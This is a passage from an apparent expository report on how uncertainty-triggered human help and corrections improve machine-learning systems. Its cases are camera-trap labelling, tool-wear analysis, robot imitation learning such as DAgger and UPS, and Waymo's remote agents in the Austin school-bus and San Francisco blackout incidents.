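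Operators can also update a model when they measure a decline, rather than on a fixed schedule. At the Texas fountains, the system detected a change in the images, and retraining restored perfect scores on the test. Another system recognised animals at most new sites but fell to 42% accuracy at a windy one, where one round of active learning brought it back to 95%.

Other work tries to avoid local training. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) uses general-purpose models to name the species and sends low-confidence images to an expert. But Alsini finds that without local examples, such models are still worse than specially trained ones at naming species.

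### Agouti in the Amsterdam dunes

Agouti is an online platform where ecologists store and label camera-trap images. One monitoring network that relies on it had 70 sites across Europe in 2024, according to *Development of the Agouti platform for the European Observatory of Wildlife* (2025). Evans, Zilber and Kissling used Agouti to label 47,597 images from 11 cameras in a Dutch nature reserve, where managers want to monitor rabbits, foxes and fallow deer (*Data from three camera trapping pilots in the Amsterdam Water Supply Dunes*, 2024).

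The platform's model first labelled each sequence, a run of pictures taken within two minutes of each other. An ecologist then looked at every sequence, even those the model was confident about. The ecologist kept correct labels, changed wrong ones and labelled from scratch any sequence the model could not classify. When the ecologist was also unsure, the sequence went to outside specialists. The model's uncertainty therefore affected how much work a sequence needed, but did not by itself determine whether a specialist was called in.

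Checking everything takes a lot of work, but it reveals errors the model made with high confidence. The ecologist kept the task manageable by judging sequences instead of single pictures. The cameras took five pictures each time they were triggered, so there were at most about 9,500 sequences to judge.

The project used version 1 of Agouti's Western Europe model until June 2022, version 2 for the rest of that year and version 4a in 2023. Evans and colleagues do not report that any version was trained on the project's dune labels. They published the labelled images so that anyone could train a model on them. Agouti invites users to share data for improving its models, and its *Automatic annotation* describes a newer European model trained on images from across the continent. The dune labels may have contributed to a later version, but this would have taken a separate decision by the platform's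 developers rather than happening automatically when someone corrected a label.

### Worn tools and random choice

A factory study includes the comparison with random choice that the Gorongosa experiment lacked. The cutting tools in metalworking machines wear down through friction, chip at the edges and collect hot metal that sticks to them. In *An Uncertainty-based Human-in-the-loop System for Industrial Tool Wear Analysis*, Treiss, Walk and Kühl (2020) trained a model to find these three kinds of damage in photographs of used tools from Ceratizit, an Austrian manufacturer. The model classifies each pixel as one of these kinds of damage or as background.

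About 94% of the pixels are background, so a model could get most of them right and still miss the damage. The researchers therefore used the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap:

Dice = 2 × pixels marked by both / (pixels marked by the model + pixels marked by the expert)

If the model marks 100 pixels as chipping, the expert marks 80, and they agree on 60, the Dice score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. The model got 97.7% of all pixels right, but its Dice score was 0.70 for friction wear and 0.24 for chipping.

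To estimate the model's uncertainty, the researchers ran it on each image 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout and calculated the entropy of the predictions at each pixel. The average entropy over the whole image predicted quality poorly, probably because the background dominated. Separate averages over the pixels assigned to each kind of damage worked much better, correlating with the Dice scores at between −0.82 and −0.93. A simple regression then combined these averages into one predicted quality score per image.

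In a simulation with 21 test images, the system handed over images in order of predicted quality, lowest first. Each handover replaced the model's output with a perfect human label. For the same number of labels, this gave better average quality than handing over images at random. The result also held for 200 photographs of city streets. No expert took part, and perfect labels are a generous assumption, since at least two of Ceratizit's experts had to discuss the unclear cases when preparing the original dataset.

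Treiss and colleagues used the labels to correct individual outputs, not to update the model. Their results therefore show that uncertainty can be used to find images that need correction, but not that training on these images would help the model more than training on random ones. It might not, because the model's uncertainty was often highest along the border between damaged and undamaged metal, where the right label for a single pixel may be ambiguous.

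### What a queue of doubtful images leaves out

The images a model is unsure about are not a representative sample of all the images it receives. In the second Gorongosa batch, waterbuck images outnumbered slender mongoose images 109 to 1, but only 13 to 1 among the images that people labelled. A model retrained only on those labels would predict slender mongooses far too often and would have few clear, ordinary pictures of waterbuck to learn from.

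Testing a model only on images from the labelling queue is also misleading. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its confident images and 40% of its doubtful ones, and a fifth of all images are doubtful. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it would score only 40% on the queued images.

Adding the confident predictions as pseudo-labels makes the mix of species more realistic, but it also adds wrong labels. In the second Gorongosa batch, 7.6% of the confident predictions were wrong, so about 6% of the whole retraining set started with a wrong label that nobody had checked. For example, people labelled 128 of the 235 aardvark images. The first model had no aardvark category, so it must have confidently assigned the other 107 to other categories.

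Miao and colleagues reduced the damage by using the improved model to replace the pseudo-labels between rounds of retraining. After learning from 128 correctly labelled aardvarks, the model could recognise some of the others, and its final accuracy on aardvarks was good. This method works only if enough examples of the species are sent to people for labelling. If the model is confidently wrong about nearly all of them, retraining reinforces the mistake.

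### Finding confident errors with a random audit

A random audit estimates how many of these errors there are. After running the model on the 623,333 new images, Miao and colleagues drew 1,000 of its confident predictions at random, and two wildlife experts checked them. The experts agreed with 88.6%, so 11.4% were wrong. There were about 490,600 confident predictions in all, which gives

hidden errors ≈ 490,600 × 11.4% ≈ 56,000

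A sample of 1,000 leaves some uncertainty. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.114 × 0.886 / 1,000) ≈ 2 percentage points

so the true number of errors is probably between 46,000 and 66,000. Before deployment, tests had suggested an error rate of 9.8% among confident predictions. This lies just inside the margin, so the audit does not prove that the model had become worse. A sample of 4,000 would halve the margin.

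The audit also gives an estimate that 91% of the final labels in the whole collection are right (78.7% × 88.6% + 21.3%), if people label all the doubtful images correctly. An expert who checks 5,000 images a day can check 1,000 in about a fifth of a working day, far less than the 27 days needed for the doubtful images.

Random audits are much worse at finding rare mistakes. The model was confidently wrong about four images of wild dogs and one of a leopard, and a random sample of 1,000 had only about a 1% chance of including any of the five. A project could instead check 50 predictions for each of the 41 categories, which would take less than half a day. To estimate the overall error rate, it would have to weight each category by its number of predictions. Even this check could miss a few wild dogs among thousands of images labelled as something common.

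The result also depends on who does the checking. Students and volunteers had labelled the original Gorongosa images, and the experts found that many of the model's confident predictions looked wrong only because those labels were mistaken. In one picture labelled "warthog", the model had correctly found a vervet monkey in the corner. A stricter audit would hide the model's answer until the experts had given their own.

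Miao and colleagues recommend repeating such checks periodically so that errors do not spread from one round of training to the next. The corrected images should go into the training set, since they provide the only human labels for images the model was confident about.

### Effects on population estimates

Ecologists usually want to know how many animals there are, and a small change in the confidence threshold can change the estimate considerably. In *Confidence Thresholds*, Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026) studied two small relatives of the kangaroo, Bennett's wallaby and the Tasmanian pademelon, on King Island in Australia. Three people spent about two weeks checking seven weeks of images. The researchers then tested what would have happened if they had skipped this check and discarded every detection below a threshold.

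The statistical model estimates the population from whether each camera recorded at least one animal in each week, not from the number of animals in the pictures. There were 194 such camera-weeks.

| Confidence threshold | Camera-weeks wrongly marked empty | Camera-weeks wrongly marked occupied | Estimated animals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 5 | 15 | 241 | 115–394 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 8 | 181 | 87–307 |
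| 0.75 | 24 | 4 | 148 | 68–256 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 3 | 117 | 54–211 |
| Every image checked by people | – | – | 142 | 63–254 |

With no threshold, the system misclassified the fewest camera-weeks (20) but overestimated the population by 70%. With a threshold of 0.75, it misclassified 28 but came within 4% of the estimate from human checking. Anschau and colleagues infer that recognising empty weeks correctly mattered more than detecting every occupied one. Choosing the threshold by overall accuracy would therefore have produced a worse population estimate.

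The close match at 0.75 is a weak reason to use that threshold elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.8 changed only four camera-weeks from occupied to empty but reduced the estimate by 31 animals. All the intervals are wide, and the researchers could identify the best threshold only because people had already checked everything. A new project would have to check at least a sample of its own camera-weeks before choosing a threshold.

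Leaving people a smaller but well-chosen part of the work can be safer than automating all of it. Alsini describes a study of three desert species in which full automation produced errors of −33% to +166% in estimates of how widely the animals occurred. When the software only removed empty pictures and people identified the animals in the rest, the estimates matched those from two human reviewers, with 97.7% less labour.

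## Robots that ask for help and learn from the corrections

A robot's mistake can change what it sees next, whereas mislabelling one camera-trap picture doesn't affect the next picture. If the robot's gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a cup, the cup may tip over, and the robot's training examples may not include a fallen cup. A request for help can therefore come too late, and the expert may have to respond with a movement instead of a label.

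### How small errors grow

Many robots learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task by operating the robot, and engineers train a network, called a policy, to predict the operator's action from the sensor readings at each moment. The demonstrations mostly show the task going well, so the policy learns little about how to recover when something goes wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert visits, then over T steps on its own it can make as many as

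T² × ε

mistakes. Suppose the policy errs on 0.1% of steps, a task takes 100 steps, and the robot never recovers from its first error. It has about a 10% chance of going wrong at some point, and when it does, it loses about half the run. That averages five wrong steps per run, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. Doubling the length of the task doubles the 0.1 but almost quadruples the five.

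Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the robot gets itself into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy.
2. The robot runs this policy and makes its own mistakes.
3. For every situation the robot reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier examples, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

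With enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T², if the expert could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. The guarantee is much weaker for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as dropping a glass.

### Who decides when the expert takes over

DAgger asks the expert for actions while the policy may be controlling the robot. This suits a computer program but not a human driver, who relies on feeling the car respond. According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), when drivers' steering takes effect only some of the time, they perceive a lag and may change how they drive, so the policy learns from distorted examples.

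In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the robot, takes control when they see it heading into danger, and hands control back when they choose. Only these recoveries become new training examples. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars. Each method they compared started with 10,000 recorded actions and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. Someone has to watch the whole time, however, and Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

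In *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), the software decides when the learned policy may act. The policy acts only if the networks in an ensemble propose similar actions and the average of those actions is close to the expert's action. Disagreement among the networks indicates an unfamiliar situation, which is more likely to be dangerous because experts tend to avoid danger.

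A practical drawback of the comparison with the expert is that the expert must supply an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes. Menda and colleagues ran their tests in simulation, where a program can supply these actions. A robot with a human helper would have to rely mainly on disagreement among the networks. In the simulations, checking for disagreement alone produced a better policy than the comparison alone. A later variant, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), takes account of novelty, risk and limits on human help.

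A person's interventions can also help set the threshold for automatic requests. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much an ensemble disagreed each time the driver took over, then averaged the last quarter of these values. They used this average as a threshold to identify situations that the finished policy handled badly, and suggested that a later system could use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

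### Asking which plan the person wants

A robot may also be unsure what its user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model write up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gets the model's probability for each. Conformal prediction then keeps the plausible options. If only one remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it shows them to a person, who picks one.

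Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reached the user's chosen success rate with 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. That success rate depends on the person answering correctly and on the robot being able to carry out whichever plan the person chooses.

### A question or a correction

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), a system that distinguishes between an unclear instruction and a movement the robot can't perform. For example, a robot may have a clear instruction to put a block in the left-hand hole but be unable to do it. Asking the user again won't help, because someone has to demonstrate the movement.

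Suppose a user says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole." UPS works through these steps:

1. The policy proposes ten possible movements.
2. A world model, a network trained to predict what the robot's cameras will record, predicts the outcome of each movement.
3. Gemini, Google's model for images and text, describes each outcome in words, and the system merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
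4. Gemini estimates the probability that each outcome is the one the user wants, with "none of the above" as a further option.
5. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a prediction set.

The contents of the set determine what the robot does next.

| Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|
| One movement | The robot carries it out |
| Several options | The robot asks the user a question, rewrites the instruction using the answer and checks again |
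| Only "none of the above" | The robot asks a person to take over and correct its movement |

The fourth step needs care because Gemini tends to be overconfident. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, Gemini tends to choose that hole and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list what the user might mean and then judge the options under each meaning:

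P(option) = Σ P(option, given the meaning) × P(meaning)

where the sum runs over the possible meanings. Say Gemini gives a 60% probability that the user is right-handed and 40% that they are left-handed. The right-hand hole then gets 60%, and "none of the above" gets the other 40%, since no proposed movement would suit a left-handed user. With a cut-off of 35%, both options enter the set and the robot asks which hole the user means. If the answer is "left", almost all the probability moves to "none of the above", and the robot requests a correction. KnowNo could have asked the same question, but it would then have assumed that the robot could reach the left-hand hole.

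### Calibrating the choice

Yuan and colleagues calibrated UPS on 80 combinations of an instruction and a starting scene. Half the instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there were two bins. For each combination, they labelled the correct options at every point where the robot would check its plan, twice for a cup task and three times for a block task. The score for the whole sequence was

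1 − (lowest probability given to any correct option at any check)

The method scores whole sequences because what the robot does at one check affects what it finds at the next. Taking the lowest probability also means a set should contain every acceptable option, so the robot asks instead of guessing between two bins.

The target was 85%, which puts the cut-off at the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. Two correct options can't both have a probability above 50%, so ambiguous instructions always score at least 0.5, and nearly all scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The cut-off must have fallen in that range, so the minimum probability for an option to enter the set was somewhere between 30% and 50%.

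The guarantee covers Gemini's choice among the descriptions. It assumes that the world model predicts each outcome correctly and that the descriptions are accurate, but Yuan and colleagues found precise insertion hard to simulate. In the tests on real robots, the proposed movements were new but the instructions came from the list used for calibration, so a user's own phrasing might cause more errors.

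### How the corrections improved the robot

When UPS requests a correction, a person guides the arm with a hand controller. The original policy keeps running without moving the robot, and the system records the difference between the policy's action and the person's. If the policy would have moved the gripper two centimetres to the left and the person moves it three, the system records one centimetre to the left. Engineers train a small network to predict these differences and another to determine when to apply them.

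The original policy stays unchanged. In the next deployment, only five of the ten proposed movements include the learned correction, so the robot keeps its old abilities even if the correction goes too far. The update also changes the options Gemini judges, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the system.

Each of the three tasks had 40 trials, half of them with ambiguous instructions. In two tasks, a real robot arm either put a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes. In the third, a simulated arm placed a square nut on a peg. The table gives the average share of steps in which a person intervened.

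| What set off the correction | Cup | Block | Simulated nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposed movement fitted the instruction (UPS) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| A watching person decided to intervene (HG-DAgger) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| The ensemble's networks disagreed (EnsembleDAgger) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger triggered requests for human help most often, probably because disagreement between its networks doesn't always mean the robot is about to fail. There are several good ways to grasp a cup, and networks that predict different grasps will disagree even if every grasp would succeed.

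The comparison between UPS and HG-DAgger is less clear. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of intervention, although reading and answering a question probably takes longer than one step of steering. But the rate for HG-DAgger leaves out the time a person spends watching. It would be fairer to compare how many minutes of attention each method needs.

The researchers gave each method the same number of corrected runs so they could compare performance after retraining. These are the success rates on the cup task, each based on 20 trials.

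| System | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% |
| Retrained with EnsembleDAgger | 40% | 50% |
| Retrained with HG-DAgger | 50% | 55% |
| UPS with questions, before retraining | 85% | 65% |
| UPS with questions, after retraining | 90% | 80% |

Most of UPS's advantage came before retraining. Choosing among ten movements and asking questions raised the success rate from 35% to 85% on clear instructions and to 65% on ambiguous ones. Retraining on the corrections then added one success on clear instructions and three on ambiguous ones. HG-DAgger's corrections added three and four successes to the original policy, which had far more room to improve and no help in choosing movements. The trials therefore support asking the right kind of question, but they don't show that UPS collects more useful corrections.

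The retrained system also stopped asking for corrections on the cup task. It failed in six of the 40 trials, each time after confidently choosing a movement it should have rejected, compared with three such errors before retraining. The difference may be due to chance, but none of the six failures would have prompted a correction for the next update.

### Predicting failure from the robot's own output

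UPS needs a world model and several calls to Gemini before the robot moves. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) checks the policy's own output for signs of trouble. It works with a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The model in the paper, π0-FAST, outputs each short movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text.

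For every token, INSIGHT calculates four numbers: the entropy of the model's probabilities, how improbable the chosen token was, and separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small network takes the whole series of numbers as input and determines whether the robot should carry out the movement or ask for help. The order of the numbers matters because a movement can drift off course gradually without high uncertainty at any single token.

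Karli and colleagues trained the network with two kinds of label. For the detailed kind, an expert marked every step at which the movement did not advance the task. The other kind takes less work and records only whether each run succeeded or failed. The test robot did four jobs in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot, over 160 runs. In another 469 runs, the objects were in different positions or were new. The table compares the predictions with the expert's step-by-step labels.

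| Method | Accuracy, familiar scenes | Needed requests made | Accuracy, changed scenes | Needed requests made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, step labels | 89% | 78% | 69% | 43% |
| INSIGHT, run labels | 76% | 19% | 59% | 10% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 48% | 82% | 50% | 75% |

The accuracy figures overstate how well these methods detect when a robot needs help. They imply that about 28% of steps in familiar scenes needed help, so a robot that never asked would be right about 72% of the time. INSIGHT trained on run labels is barely more accurate than that. The version trained on step labels is clearly useful in familiar scenes, but when the scene changes, which is when a robot is most likely to need help, it misses more than half the steps that need it. The threshold on entropy catches most of those steps, but it asks so often that its overall accuracy is no better than random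 guessing between the two answers.

Karli and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a step "needs help" is also subjective. They tested only the prediction of when a step needs help. They did not have anyone step in when the system asked, or retrain the robot on any corrections.

### Corrections in factories and long runs

Robots that do longer or commercial work have also learned from operators, but uncertainty did not trigger the corrections in the two cases described here. Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model that made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled packaging boxes in a factory. As in HG-DAgger, an expert watched some of the practice runs and took over by remote control to prevent or repair mistakes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*).

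The robot also learned from its unassisted attempts. A person marked each run as a success or a failure, and a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. An action was labeled "positive" if it brought success sufficiently closer than this network predicted, and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections were always labeled "positive". The policy trained on all the actions and their labels, then ran with the label set to "positive". This more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures.

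The results don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of practice. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes. Taking over disrupts the run, experts do so inconsistently, and their interventions do little to make a robot faster. The network that predicts the remaining steps can also detect failures, so it might be able to trigger requests for help, but here it was used to grade training data.

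*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens project in Erlangen, Germany, that did not use live takeovers. The team adapted an earlier Physical Intelligence model to pick up a transparent bag of accessories and tuck it into a box. They collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, and made the task harder in three rounds. They moved to the next round only after the robot succeeded at least 70% of the time.

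Between rounds, the engineers reviewed the robot's failures and recorded 242 demonstrations of how to recover from them. In each demonstration, an operator steered the robot into a bad position and then out again. Zhu and colleagues warn that these positions may not match the ones the robot reaches by itself, the mismatch that DAgger was designed to avoid. The final success rate fell short of expectations, and the researchers recommend that operators interrupt the robot during future test runs.

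Takeovers might not have been enough to prevent the failures. In 65% of the failed runs, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and many failures arose because the cameras had a poor view. If a person beside the robot corrects it because of a cable its cameras miss, the policy learns an action without the visual information it needs to tell when to use it. Zhu and colleagues suggest also using the camera on the robot's other arm.

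### Late requests and needless ones

The two versions of INSIGHT show a tradeoff between asking for help early and asking rarely. In failed runs, the version trained on step labels first asked at step 5.6 on average. The version trained on run labels first asked at step 7.9, by which point progress had sometimes already stalled. But the step-label version also made 0.71 requests per successful run, compared with 0.12 for the run-label version.

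Suppose a robot does 100 runs, of which 80 would succeed without help. The eager version would ask for help about 57 times during those 80 runs, and the cautious one about 10 times. Tests on familiar scenes suggest that the eager version would flag about 19 of the 20 failing runs and the cautious one about 15. If every flagged failure could be prevented, the eager version would save four or five more runs but interrupt people needlessly about 47 more times. This is worthwhile only if a failed run is at least ten times as bad as an interruption, which might be true of dropping a glass but probably not of folding a shirt badly.

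Frequent requests can also make the help worse. Kelly and colleagues point out that switching control back and forth can destabilise a vehicle even when the person and the policy would each drive it safely alone. A robot that asks for a correction should therefore let the person finish the recovery, even if its uncertainty falls after a second or two.

With UPS, the robot asks for help before it moves, which gives the person time to answer while the cup is still upright. This works only for problems the world model can predict. If the cup slips during the movement, the robot needs a check that runs as it moves, or a person watching.

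## Waymo's robotaxis and their remote helpers

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, lets its cars request help from people in distant offices while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. A robotaxi that waits for an answer in a junction blocks the road, whereas a robot arm can pause above a cup until someone responds. Waymo's arrangement failed in two ways in the winter of 2025–26. An agent gave a car in Austin, Texas, the wrong answer about a school bus, and a power cut in San Francisco led to so many requests for help that the answers came too late.

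### How a car gets an answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the exchange as mostly questions and answers. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may send the agent a question about which lane they close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. For harder problems, the agent can request that the car use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

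Agents do not watch the cars continuously. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (February 2026), Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explains that each request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of task. The agent answers within "a matter of seconds" on average, then returns to a shared pool. The software keeps making decisions while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It can also reject the agent's advice. McNamara says Waymo has never used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but has used it only in training.

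The agents are not there to prevent collisions, since even a response within a few seconds would be too slow. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account of an accident in Santa Monica in which a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. An agent would not have had time to read a question before the impact.

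Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, though not every car is on the road at once. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A US team handles the most complex cases, such as collisions.

### What Waymo does not publish

Waymo has not disclosed what triggers a request. McNamara says only that a car sends one when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the software could confidently proceed. The trigger could be an uncertainty estimate, a fixed rule for certain situations or a mixture of the two.

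Waymo also treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he asked refused to give this figure. The number of staff sets only a loose upper limit on it. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate is probably much lower, but we can't tell from the staffing figures whether a car gets human advice every ten miles or every thousand.

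McNamara says better software has reduced requests per mile. Waymo logs every exchange and checks samples of the agents' work. Neither the letter nor the 2024 description says whether agents' answers become training examples, so it is unclear how directly the answers improve the model.

### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Its preliminary account of the Austin event is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

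At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

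The Waymo car sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No" after another car had passed on the Waymo car's right. The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The software had therefore made the right decision before it asked for help, and the expert was wrong.

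The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or why the software acted on the answer. The explanations below are therefore possibilities.

The question combines several others. An agent might answer "No" because the vehicle is not a school bus, because its lights are off, or because "signals" seems to mean turn signals, and the software receives the same answer in each case. Two separate questions, such as "Is this a school bus?" and "Is its stop arm out?", would be harder to misread, and a "can't tell" button would let an unsure agent avoid guessing. A wrong "No" is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait briefly.

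The agent's view may also have been poor. A flashing light can look dark at the moment someone glances at it, and the three cars that overtook the bus passed between it and the Waymo car's cameras. The agent may have seen other drivers carry on and concluded that the bus was not loading. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. This seems less likely, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it requested help, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. The agent may also have been rushed, since McNamara says that Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness.

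The third possibility is that the software gave the answer too much weight. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus is loading at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait until the chance that the bus is loading falls below about 1%. A "No" from a second agent would lower that chance to 0.4% if the two agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be if both agents had the same obstructed view.

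Waymo says its safeguard is that the car can reject bad advice. McNamara gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the agent advises. But the duty to stay behind a school bus depends on the fact that the agent denied, so accepting the agent's answer may have removed the software's reason to stay behind the bus. Markey's office argues that the event casts doubt on the industry's assurances that cars ignore dangerous advice. The office also criticises Waymo for using overseas agents without US driving licences, but this agent was in Michigan.

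### Incidents after the school-bus recall

The Austin car should already have had software meant to prevent such incidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses in October 2025. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars by 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall of this kind requires only a software update.

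Incidents continued after software updates. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district counted five that month, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). By late January, Blad reports, the district had recorded 23 since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The NTSB is also looking into incidents in Austin on 14 January and 25 March, the second of which is reported in Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The district asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were picking up and dropping off students, and Waymo refused.

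Cameras on the school buses recorded the Austin violations. They checked every car that passed a bus, including any that made an error with high confidence and never requested remote help. Their value also depended on the school district owning them, because the district could publish the number of violations without Waymo's agreement.

Waymo sought data from outside its own fleet. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met with the school district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. Waymo maintained that its November update had "meaningfully improved" the cars' performance.

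On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public, and the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

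To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of times the cars encountered school buses as well as the number of violations. Even if most of the incidents came after the update, the cars may have improved, because that period may have been longer and they may have met more school buses. For example, if they illegally passed 10 buses in 20,000 encounters before the update and 15 in 60,000 after it, 60% of the incidents would have followed the update even though the rate had halved.

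The January event also shows a limit to what better recognition can do. The car stopped for the bus, so its software had apparently recognised the need to stop. Preventing a repeat would require changing the question put to the remote agent, the agent's tools or the rule for using the agent's answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some of them, the cars sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that they could go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when it first deployed the cars.

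Waymo (2026) gives the sequence of events in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed at around midday, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began clearing cars from the streets.

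The city's records suggest that problems started earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), from the agency that manages the city's streets and public transport, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

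Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times to report blocked roads, spending a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

### 1,593 stops, not 1,593 cars

Some accounts overstate the number of stranded cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), summarising a March 2026 hearing, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and Local News Matters gives the same figure. Waymo's filing shows that this figure counts stops, not cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car.

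The regulator's definition covers stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary. Some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, so dividing that number by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The SFMTA calculates that people may have had to retrieve cars in up to 64 cases, and the SFCTA puts the number at 63 or more.

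Waymo initially withheld the number of stops, citing trade secrets at a conference with the regulator on 9 January (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It released the figure three weeks later but still has not said how long the stops lasted.

### Why the requests overwhelmed the staff

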